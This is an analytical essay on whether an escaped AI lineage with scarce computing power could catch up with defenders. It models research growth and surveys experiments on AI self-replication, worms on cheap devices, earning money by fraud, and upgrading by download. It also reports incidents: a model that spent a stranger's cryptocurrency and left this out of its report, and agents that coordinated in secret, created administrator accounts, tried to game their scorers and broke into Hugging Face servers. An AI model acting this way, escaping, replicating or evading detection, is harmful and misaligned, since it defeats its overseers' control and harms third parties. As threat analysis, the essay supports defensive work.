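Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that such an advantage doesn't require a sudden explosion in AI progress. In a *soft takeoff*, AI changes the world roughly as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. A technological lead of 30 years was probably too small for one country to dominate the others before the Industrial Revolution, but probably large enough during and after it. Kokotajlo inferred that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up, so a soft takeoff might require a lead of only four months to three years. Companies often have leads of that length, and one that hoarded its discoveries might keep its lead for several years.

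In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (January 2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the last step because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Likewise, if two companies keep all their discoveries secret, the leader gets further ahead in ideas but stays the same number of months ahead.

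Most of a company's ideas come from elsewhere. Kokotajlo supposed that 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also helps the follower. The leader's advantage in months then shrinks sharply, because public research lets the follower cover the same ground much faster than before. He still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough of a lead.

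An escaped lineage would do far less than 30 per cent of the world's research. In Kokotajlo's comparison, it is the rear car and has a much weaker engine, so without wind it falls further behind, measured in time as well as distance. A strong enough wind would let it keep up.

Kokotajlo also suggested that a small lineage could win without outgrowing its rivals. Small groups have often gained control of large ones, and he imagined a company's own AIs taking it over, after which the company would take over a government through lobbying and activism. A lineage that did this would acquire the larger side's computers and legal authority. Its success would depend on how well institutions resist manipulation, much more than on growth rates.

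### Two sides improving at once

Stories about an intelligence explosion usually have only one AI improving itself. The field's standard growth model can help show what happens when the defenders' AI does so too. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, through better software alone. Such progress would suit an escaped lineage well, because more computers would be expensive and conspicuous.

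*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the model from earlier economic work on research. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given computer can do, and let *C* be the computing power available for research. The derivation has three steps:

1. More researchers make more progress, but doubling their number less than doubles the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Progress is therefore proportional to the amount of research labour raised to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1.
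2. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. A second number, β (beta), measures how quickly this happens.
3. Once AI does the research, the amount of research labour is *C* × *A*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers.

Together these give the proportional growth rate of the software, with *k* as a constant:

growth rate of *A* = *k* · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ − β)

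The returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Every time efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too. If *r* is above 1, each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, so it comes sooner. If *r* is 1, the extra workers offset the extra difficulty, and efficiency doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, although growth never stops.

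Now suppose that a lineage escapes with the same software as the defenders but only 1/10,000 of their computing power, and let λ be 0.5. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the lineage's software at first improves 100 times more slowly. Suppose also that the defenders begin at a pace that would double their software in six months. Both sides start at 1:

| Returns to research | Defenders after 1 year | Defenders after 2 years | Lineage after 2 years |
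|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 1.03 |
| *r* = 1 | 4 | 16 | 1.03 |
| *r* = 2 | 5.5 | 113 | 1.03 |

In every row, the lineage follows the same path as the defenders, but 100 times more slowly. It takes almost two years to make the progress they make in a week. A higher *r* makes the path steeper for both sides, but the defenders reach the steep part first.

When *r* is below 1, the ratio of the lineage's software efficiency to the defenders' eventually settles at the ratio of their computing power raised to the power *r*/(1 − *r*), because the defenders run into harder problems while the lineage is still working on easier ones. For *r* = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the lineage's software ends up 1/10,000 as efficient as the defenders', though it would take centuries to fall that far behind. When *r* is 1, the gap widens steadily without limit. When *r* is 2, the defenders' software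 efficiency becomes infinite under the formula shortly before the end of the third year, by which time the lineage's has improved by about 4 per cent.

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so something would have to limit its growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth could head towards infinity only if the time needed for each round of improvement shrank towards zero. Training a model or building a chip probably takes some minimum time, so growth would more likely speed up to a very fast steady rate and then level off near a ceiling. This minimum would stop the defenders from accelerating indefinitely, and an escaped lineage might one day match their growth rate. The gap would then stop widening, but it would not close.

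The Forethought essay on countries reaches a similar result for whole economies. If growth accelerates with size, an economy that starts half as large as another will only have doubled by the time the larger one approaches infinity. Other countries could trade with each other, so a single country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. An escaped lineage would have far less than half, but it could trade under a false identity and grow along with the economy around it.

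The result also depends on λ, although no value of λ makes the smaller side improve faster than the larger one. If research consisted of long chains of steps that had to happen in order, extra computers would add little, so λ would be low and the lineage would lose less by being small. At λ = 0.25 it would improve 10 times more slowly than the defenders instead of 100 times, and at λ = 1 it would improve 10,000 times more slowly.

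*C* counts only the computers that a side uses for research, which could narrow the gap. If the defenders used 1 per cent of their computing power for research and the lineage used all of its own, a 10,000-fold difference in total computing power would become a 100-fold difference in research computing. At λ = 0.5, the lineage would then be 10 times slower. But it could not use everything for research, because it would also have to earn money and stay hidden.

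The model measures efficiency, so it may understate the effect of AIs becoming more intelligent as well as cheaper to run. Greater intelligence would help both sides, though, and the defenders could still buy more of it. Self-improvement that works the same way for both sides does not let a much smaller side catch up, however high its returns are.

### What would let the smaller side catch up

The lineage can catch up only if it differs from the defenders in something other than size. The six main candidates for that difference follow, and the example in which the lineage has 1/10,000 of the defenders' computing power gives a rough idea of how large each would have to be.

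**The lineage starts ahead.** Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely mainly on this, as Kokotajlo did in 2019. Their arguments concern the first AI to improve itself, which may have a large lead before anyone reacts. An escaped AI would be in that position if it was much better than the defenders' models, or if it began improving itself before the defenders had AI that could do research.

A software lead does not last long by itself against defenders with 10,000 times as much computing power. With *r* = 1, a lineage whose software was eight times as efficient as the defenders' would lose its lead in about 18 months. With *r* = 2, greater efficiency speeds up further progress, but the lineage's software would have to be 100 million times as efficient as the defenders' to improve as fast. A lineage that started ahead would therefore have to use its lead quickly, either to cause harm or to gather more computers.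 This is why Yudkowsky's scenario includes hardware theft.

Much would remain to be done even then, as Forethought's calculation for a company shows. A company with a monopoly on the best AI might own $1 trillion of machinery and other physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. To overtake the rest in nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Forethought thinks this is unlikely but plausible for a company that can build factories openly, which a hidden lineage could not do.

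**Knowledge leaks to the lineage.** These leaks could help it more than anything it discovered by itself. Suppose it learns each of the defenders' discoveries after six months. With *r* = 1, its software stays about half as efficient as theirs, however few computers it has. With *r* = 2, the same delay leaves it further behind as progress accelerates. Its software would be about half as efficient as the defenders' after six months, but only a sixth as efficient after two years.

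If the defenders published everything immediately and the lineage published nothing, it would have all their discoveries plus its own, which would add only 1 per cent to its rate of progress. With *r* = 1, that would put it about 15 per cent ahead after ten years, provided that it found things the defenders had missed. Leaks can therefore keep a lineage close behind the defenders but do little to help it overtake them. None of the writers above used leaks to argue that an escaped AI could catch up, but Hanson's account of how ideas spread supports that argument, as does Forethought's view that copying is the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the others.

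**Safety work slows the defenders.** Yudkowsky suggested in a footnote that a careful project might require its AI to prove that each change to itself preserves its goals. He thought this would be "a significant handicap over less restrained competitors" even if the project had more hardware or better researchers. In the example, the handicap would have to slow the defenders more than 100-fold before the lineage gained on them. If the lineage had a hundredth of their computing power, a slowdown of a little more than tenfold would be enough.

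A tenfold slowdown from reviews is more plausible than it sounds if they take a fixed amount of time. Suppose defenders spend two months checking each new version of their AI. If designing and training a version takes four months, the checks make each round one and a half times as long. If AI later cuts design and training to one week, the same checks make each round almost ten times as long. This handicap would grow as research sped up, so later escapes could be *more* dangerous. But automated checks might get faster too, and the lineage might also check its own successors, since one with different goals could turn against it.

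**The defenders slow down for other reasons**, such as an agreed pause in AI development. A lineage would not be party to the agreement, so it could gain on the defenders even if it improved slowly. In the example, though, its software would take about 50 years to double at *r* = 1. A pause would help it much more if it had a hundredth of the defenders' computing power, which would cut the doubling time to five years, or if it could keep adding computers during the pause.

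**Capability nears a ceiling.** Suppose no software can be more than 100 times as efficient as today's. At *r* = 1, the defenders would reach that limit in a little over three years, while the lineage would need more than 300 years by its own research. A ceiling therefore helps the lineage mostly if discoveries leak, because it can catch up by copying the last ones once nobody is making new ones. It would then have software as good as the defenders', though still far fewer computers. An AI that escaped late could already be at the limit, facing defenders with little room left to improve.

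**A fixed threshold may be enough.** If the lineage only had to reach a fixed level of capability to be dangerous, it would not have to catch up with the defenders, and their growth would matter only for how soon they found it. The lineage in the example would still take decades to become twice as capable through its own research. With leaks to copy, it would reach a fixed level of software about six months after the defenders' AI did. It would get there on the same date whether it had escaped that year or five years earlier, as long as it had survived and had the computers to run what it copied.

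## How much research progress is possible with little computing power

The growth model in the last section treated computing power as a single quantity, but an AI doing research would need it both to run copies of itself and to test their ideas, usually by training a model and checking whether a change helped. Testing would be harder for a lineage in hiding to arrange. Copies of an AI can run on separate machines in different countries, but training a large model takes many chips with fast connections between them. A lineage on scattered hardware could therefore have plenty of AI labour and very little *experimental computing power*, while one confined to a few good machines would have little of either.

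### Estimates of the returns to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the returns to research, *r*, for the research group Epoch AI, using the history of three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives their central values as 1.2 to 1.9. Software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort grows 1.8-fold if *r* is 1.2, or 1.4-fold if *r* is 1.9. Because both values are above 1, progress would speed up once AI did all the research, but the paper cautions that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. An earlier survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho found only that returns this high were possible, with evidence that varied by field.

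These estimates may be too high for a small lineage. Developers' computing budgets grew enormously over the same years, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments. A lineage with a fixed handful of chips could not scale up its experiments in the same way.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing experiments in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely replace experiments, for instance by choosing them more carefully or learning more from small ones. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon add little without more chips to test their ideas. At 0, research needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions,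 as a bus company needs drivers and buses.

If the stock of computers is fixed and σ is below 1, total research effort has an upper limit no matter how many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu show that progress could then explode only if ideas were so easy to find that a constant number of human researchers would also cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that computing and labour replace each other easily. But the leading models were also growing, so an experiment at close to full size needed more and more chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number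 of near-full-size experiments in place of raw computing power. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

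An invented example shows what the disagreement means for an escaped lineage. Suppose it has a hundredth of the defenders' AI labour but only a ten-thousandth of their experimental computing power, and that both inputs matter equally to the defenders. If σ is 2.58, its research effort is about 1/280 of theirs. If σ is 0, it is 1/10,000, because most of its copies have nothing to test their ideas on. With λ at 0.5, as in the last section, its software would at first improve more slowly than the defenders' by a factor of about 17 if σ is 2.58 and 100 if σ is 0. A 17-fold handicap is small enough that slow safety reviews by the defenders could cancel much of it.

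If the lineage had a ten-thousandth as much of each input as the defenders, its research effort would be a ten-thousandth of theirs for any value of σ.

A low σ would also slow the defenders, because doubling their AI researchers would not double their research effort unless they also bought more chips. This would help a lineage of escaped AIs that relied on leaked discoveries, since learning about them late would leave it less far behind when progress is steady.

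### Discoveries that pay off only at scale

Research with little computing power depends on small experiments being a good guide to large models, and evidence from the recent history of AI suggests that they often are not. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms had made training language models roughly 20,000 times more efficient in about a decade. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which innovations were responsible by removing innovations from small models and measuring how much more computing power the models then needed to perform equally well.

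Most innovations were worth less than a factor of 2 each. Together, all those tested were worth a factor of about 8. They included the switch from the LSTM, an older design for language models, to the transformer, which replaced it after 2017. Adding published estimates for changes that could not be tested brought the total to about 76.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to gains that grow with scale. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold when they used a stricter standard of performance, which takes more computing power to reach. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes made up 88 per cent of the gains they could account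 for. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent.

The large figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters and depend on how steeply LSTMs improve with scale. The experiments also left out better training data and everything invented after 2023.

If the pattern holds, a new design worth a factor of 350 to a large company might be worth a factor of 8 to a lineage that trains small models, even if the lineage copied it perfectly. Leaked research would then be worth much less to the lineage than to the defenders, whereas in the last section's model it was worth the same to both. Stolen *weights* would still keep all the benefit of the computing power used to train them. The lineage would also have trouble making such discoveries itself because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a method can look unimpressive in a small test, or even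 make a small model worse, and still greatly improve a large one.

All of this concerns training a model from scratch, which a lineage might never do. It would start with a model that somebody else had trained, and could fine-tune it, write better supporting software or reduce the computing power it needs to run. Gundlach and colleagues did not test these improvements, but they cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to ten times as much training. However, these models need more computing power each time they run, which a lineage might struggle to supply.

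### Research on a single chip

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured what AI can discover with very little hardware. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one H100, an Nvidia datacentre chip, for up to 40 hours. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same in every attempt, carried out the experiments so that the test would measure judgement about experiments rather than programming skill.

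Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same chip, time limits and coding agent. At least two experts attempted each problem, and models were scored against the best attempt. A model scores 2 if it reaches the same result as the best expert in half the chip time.

| Researcher | Efficiency relative to the best expert | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |
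| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Best expert on each problem | 1 | |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 |

The hardware for this kind of research is cheap. At the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, 40 hours on the chip costs $100. But an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the AI models must have cost at least $180, more than the experiments. The efficiency score leaves out that expense, but a lineage would have to account for it because its thinking and its experiments would compete for the same few chips.

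The results for Opus 5.0 are some of the most direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. With the same chip time, its efficiency more than doubled between the lowest and highest effort settings. Making it think for longer between experiments raised its efficiency by another 38 per cent, although the margin of error includes no gain, and raised its total cost by 53 per cent. These results favour the higher of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, at least for problems that fit on one chip.

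AI is also getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which can make running them unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. They compared the models with a simple baseline, which guesses that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. Random variation makes some error unavoidable, and the best models' error was about halfway between that minimum and the baseline's error.

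Between December 2025 and the release of Opus 5.5, the efficiency of the leading models doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results doubled much more slowly, about every 14.6 months, and Opus 5.5 finished only 14 per cent ahead of the best experts. The models mostly reached good solutions sooner, by tuning and combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human experts did not invent one either.

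TasteVal problems come with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by half or more, though four problems are too few to establish the size of the effect. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth studying. Anthropic's *TASTE* (2026) tests a related skill, choosing the better of two proposals for safety research. This kind of judgement is hard to score, because even human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only an estimated 77 per cent of the time. Bad choices would set a lineage back more if it could run only a few experiments.

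TasteVal makes it plausible that a lineage with a few chips could do useful research. It isn't evidence that the lineage would gain on the defenders, who can run equally good models on many more chips. If the lineage used GLM 5.3 and the defenders used Opus 5.5, the lineage would get only about a quarter as much research done per hour of chip time as the defenders.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI could keep algorithmic progress accelerating by itself. On their measure, research effort would have to rise by at least 0.154 for each extra point on an index of AI capability, but they estimate that it rises by about 0.09. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that better judgement about experiments could make up the difference, but only in a laboratory that spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of the budget went to people,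 progress would not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. An escaped lineage has no human researchers to pay, so it could meet the condition of spending nothing on them before any company did, but it would also have no human colleagues to help when its own abilities fell short.

### Research inside the laboratories

By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research division were doing 3.1 days of work for each human workday, but they still needed human help, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. They also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

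In November, OpenAI said that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The results varied by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of difficult programming tasks related to running finished models. A lineage would need this kind of programming to run itself on unfamiliar machines.

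A team from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports the team's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Globaia's online summary adds that the AI mostly helped human researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

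METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. The extra speed came from something else, but Anthropic may still have needed all the computing power it used. Anthropic and OpenAI both have far more chips than an escaped lineage could expect at first. Udinmwen reported that some OpenAI researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI a day. At $2.50 an hour each, that would rent nearly 400 H100 chips around the clock.

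OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its progress and expects it may matter more as other obstacles disappear. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the agents. On 7 August, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on one class of models. Those models' computing power fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 per cent of the reduction, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects current trends to lead to an AI that can design its own successor if they continue far enough and there is "enough compute".

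### Measuring research under a tight budget

A developer could measure directly how much research slows down when chips are scarce. It would give several identical teams of AI agents the same strong model and the same goal, such as reducing the computing power needed to run that model, with no human help. One team might have 1,000 chips, another 100 and another 10, and each would decide how to divide them between running the agents and running experiments. Some teams would have to work without fast connections between their chips, as a scattered lineage would. After a few months, the developer would test each team's best discoveries on models of several sizes to see which ones helped only large models.

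Suppose a team with a hundredth of the chips still progressed a third as fast. If that pattern continued, a lineage with a ten-thousandth of the defenders' chips would progress about a ninth as fast as the defenders, and the defenders' delays could offset much of that gap. If the smaller team instead progressed a hundredth as fast, the lineage would progress a ten-thousandth as fast as the defenders and would depend almost entirely on what it could copy or steal.

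Nobody appears to have published a comparison like this. Jaffe and Sherburn did recalculate their results for smaller budgets and found that the best models kept their advantage over the experts. Opus 5.5 was between 2.0 and 2.4 times as efficient at every budget from 10 to 40 hours. However, these budgets span only a fourfold range, and the results compare AI with people working under the same limits, not a team of AIs that has little computing power with one that has a lot.

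## How much computing power an escaped lineage could gather before it is stopped

An escaped lineage needs computing power for anything it does, whether research, fraud or hacking, and it may start with a single server. How dangerous it becomes depends on how fast it can add machines and how long it has before somebody finds it.

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* described how this could happen in November 2024, when no AI could yet do most of what the scenario required. In the scenario, an AI first gets out of human control through theft, open release or its own efforts. It then earns or steals money, buys computing power, and spreads over enough hidden sites to survive attempts to shut it down. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that AI agents with 5 per cent of the market for business email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect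 payments, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The population might grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

METR nonetheless gave this threat a lower priority than some others, and has since put much of its effort into studying AI agents inside the companies that build them. Comparing the amounts of computing power involved supports that choice. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, $200 million a year would rent about 9,000 H100s around the clock. That would be an enormous amount of hardware for a criminal gang, but two dozen OpenAI researchers would also use about $200 million worth of AI a year if each used $23,000 worth a day, as the company's heaviest users do.

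There is little direct evidence of how well an AI could raise money. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways to get money for the number, all of which failed, and eventually found a free email provider that did not require one. Kovacs's *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model without funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Both models sought money only to finish their assigned tasks, so neither case shows how much an AI could earn if it tried to build up savings.

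### Copying itself to new machines

Researchers have tested replication more thoroughly. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, copying model weights off the machine that holds them, installing them on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The five leading models they tested could rent cloud servers and copy weights past simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting deployments. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

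Another experiment that year tested only whether an AI system could start a separate working copy of itself. Of 32 systems, 11 did so without human help. The systems already had access to their own weights and did not have to break into anything, so the task was closer to ordinary system administration than to an escape.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI, published an experiment in May 2026 in which an agent also had to break into another computer over a network before copying model weights to it and starting the copy. The copy then attacked the next target. The success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, each succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts.

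Palisade made the targets easy. The website Live in the Future points out that each one ran a web application that a competent administrator would have patched, and had chips that could run the model. Palisade also told the agents to replicate, and the software running the agents approved their commands automatically. Anthropic and OpenAI do not give outsiders their weights, so the results for Claude and GPT measure how well those models can install a different model on somebody else's computer. Copying their own weights off a guarded server would be a separate and probably much harder task.

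A lineage with a 33 per cent success rate could still spread, because its population grows if each copy makes more than one new copy on average before defenders remove it. A copy that tried four targets before being removed would make 1.3 new copies on average, so the population would grow. If defenders removed it after two attempts, the average would be 0.7 and the population would shrink. How quickly defenders remove copies can therefore matter as much as how skilled the AI is.

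In the Palisade experiment, the lineage needed computers with specialised chips, which are fairly scarce and usually watched by their owners. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, asked whether a lineage could do without such chips. Other researchers had shown earlier in 2026 that AI agents could act like a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and carry model weights across a cluster of datacentre chips. Zhou and Freeman tried the kind of hardware found in smart ovens and unbranded television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of device.

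*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it slowly. In the second, the researchers planted an AI worm on a simulated network of eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2 completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

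GLM-5.2 is much larger than the models that ran on the cheap devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate, and think small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, without any change to the weights.

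Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, dismissed the study's headline claim, objecting that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no password. These are good reasons to doubt that the study demonstrated a working threat. The missing password is a weaker objection than it looks, though, because criminals' worms have spread for years through badly secured household devices without AI. The new and uncertain part is whether a small model can install itself on unfamiliar hardware and keep going.

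### More copies and better models

Zhou and Freeman estimate that a network of cheap devices would double in size every few days. At three days per doubling, a lineage could go from one device to a million in two months if there were enough vulnerable devices to infect. A million TV boxes could run more than 60,000 slow copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, which might be plenty for fraud, but the boxes would be of very little use for training a better model.

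A rough calculation shows why. A cheap TV box can do perhaps 100 billion calculations a second and an H100 about a million billion, so one H100 matches about 10,000 boxes. Suppose that training a frontier model takes 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. The largest training runs may well need more.

| Hardware | Equivalent in H100s | Time to do as much calculation as the training run |
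|---|---|---|
| 1 million TV boxes | 100 | about 250 years |
| Chips rented for $200 million a year | 9,000 | about 2.7 years |
| The developer's own cluster | 100,000 | 90 days |

The lineage would need a billion boxes to match the developer's cluster, even if the boxes could work together efficiently. Household broadband is thousands of times slower than the connections between chips in a datacentre. Memory would also be an obstacle. A trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 250 boxes with 4 gigabytes each, and training it would take several times as much memory as running it.

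A lineage could still fine-tune a small model on a few good chips, or try some of the research that TasteVal measured. For either purpose, a single hijacked server with eight H100s would match 80,000 TV boxes in raw calculation and be much more useful in practice. Household devices are harder for defenders to clean up because nobody is in charge of all of them. But datacentre security matters far more for preventing a lineage from training its own stronger successor.

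### Upgrading by download

An escaped lineage could switch to each new open-weight model instead of training its own successor. Its lag behind the best AI would then stay the same for as long as the lag of open-weight models did.

Suppose the capability of the defenders' AI doubles every six months and open-weight models are six months behind it. An AI escapes from a leading company when it is exactly as capable as the defenders' AI. At first every open-weight model is worse than the escaped AI, so the lineage gains nothing by switching and falls behind as the defenders improve. Six months later, open-weight models have reached the escaped AI's level, but the defenders' AI has become twice as capable. From then on, the lineage can adopt each new release and stay at half the defenders' capability indefinitely. If open-weight models were a year behind, the lineage would settle at a quarter.

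On TasteVal, the best open-weight model tested was roughly six months behind Claude Opus 5.5, although the margins of error are wide and the gap may be quite different for hacking or persuasion.

Under these conditions, a lineage's capability depends mostly on the current date and hardly at all on when it escaped. By 2030, a lineage that escaped in 2027 and one that escaped in 2029 could be running the same downloaded model. The older lineage would have had two more years to collect machines, money and stolen passwords, but defenders would also have had two more years to find it.

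Larger models need better hardware. A trillion-parameter model would need about 16 H100s, at one byte per parameter and with some working memory to spare. Renting them at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $350,000 a year. A lineage confined to TV boxes could not run such a model, but small models are improving. If Zhou and Freeman's forecast is right, the same boxes could run a much more capable model at the end of 2026 than at the beginning.

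The lineage would also have to trust its successor. A downloaded model might not share the escaped AI's goals, and might refuse to take part or even alert somebody. Fine-tuning could make it more cooperative, but an AI that cared a great deal about its goals might hesitate to entrust them to a quickly modified model that someone else had trained. Defenders could also download the same model to study how it behaves and what traces it leaves, which they usually cannot do with an AI stolen from a private server.

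The lineage doesn't control the supply of open-weight models. If companies stopped publishing models close to the frontier, it would be stuck with the last good release and would start to fall behind the defenders again. A pause that applied only to unreleased models would help the lineage, because open-weight models could then catch up with the defenders' models and the lineage could use them.

### How long agents went unnoticed in 2026

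A lineage needs time, whether it spreads by worm or upgrades by download. Nobody knows how much time it would have, but several incidents in 2026 show how long AI agents could act against outside systems before their developers noticed.

The largest is the Hugging Face affair. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for each other on an internal service meant for downloading software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first used the notes to ask for files they needed to complete their tasks. An internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator access to the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

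The agents then used the service so heavily that it broke down on 4 July. Investigators found the administrator-level break-in the next day, took the service offline and patched the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The managers responsible for security incidents did not yet understand that agents had been communicating with each other or why it mattered.

A new message board appeared on 8 July, and this time many more agents found it. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, even though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, and some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information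 for the others. METR judged that the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. A large population of copies may therefore be more capable than any one of them, at least when they cooperate this well.

About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July to try to learn how the scoring program worked. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. A large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July when their runs ended, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July, so the attack was over before OpenAI knew its models were responsible.

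Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been broken into, but it did not know who was responsible. On the 19th, OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity by agents inside its systems. The next day, its investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and realised the two cases were probably connected. They stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down almost all work involving that family of models, but it found and stopped one more version on the 29th.

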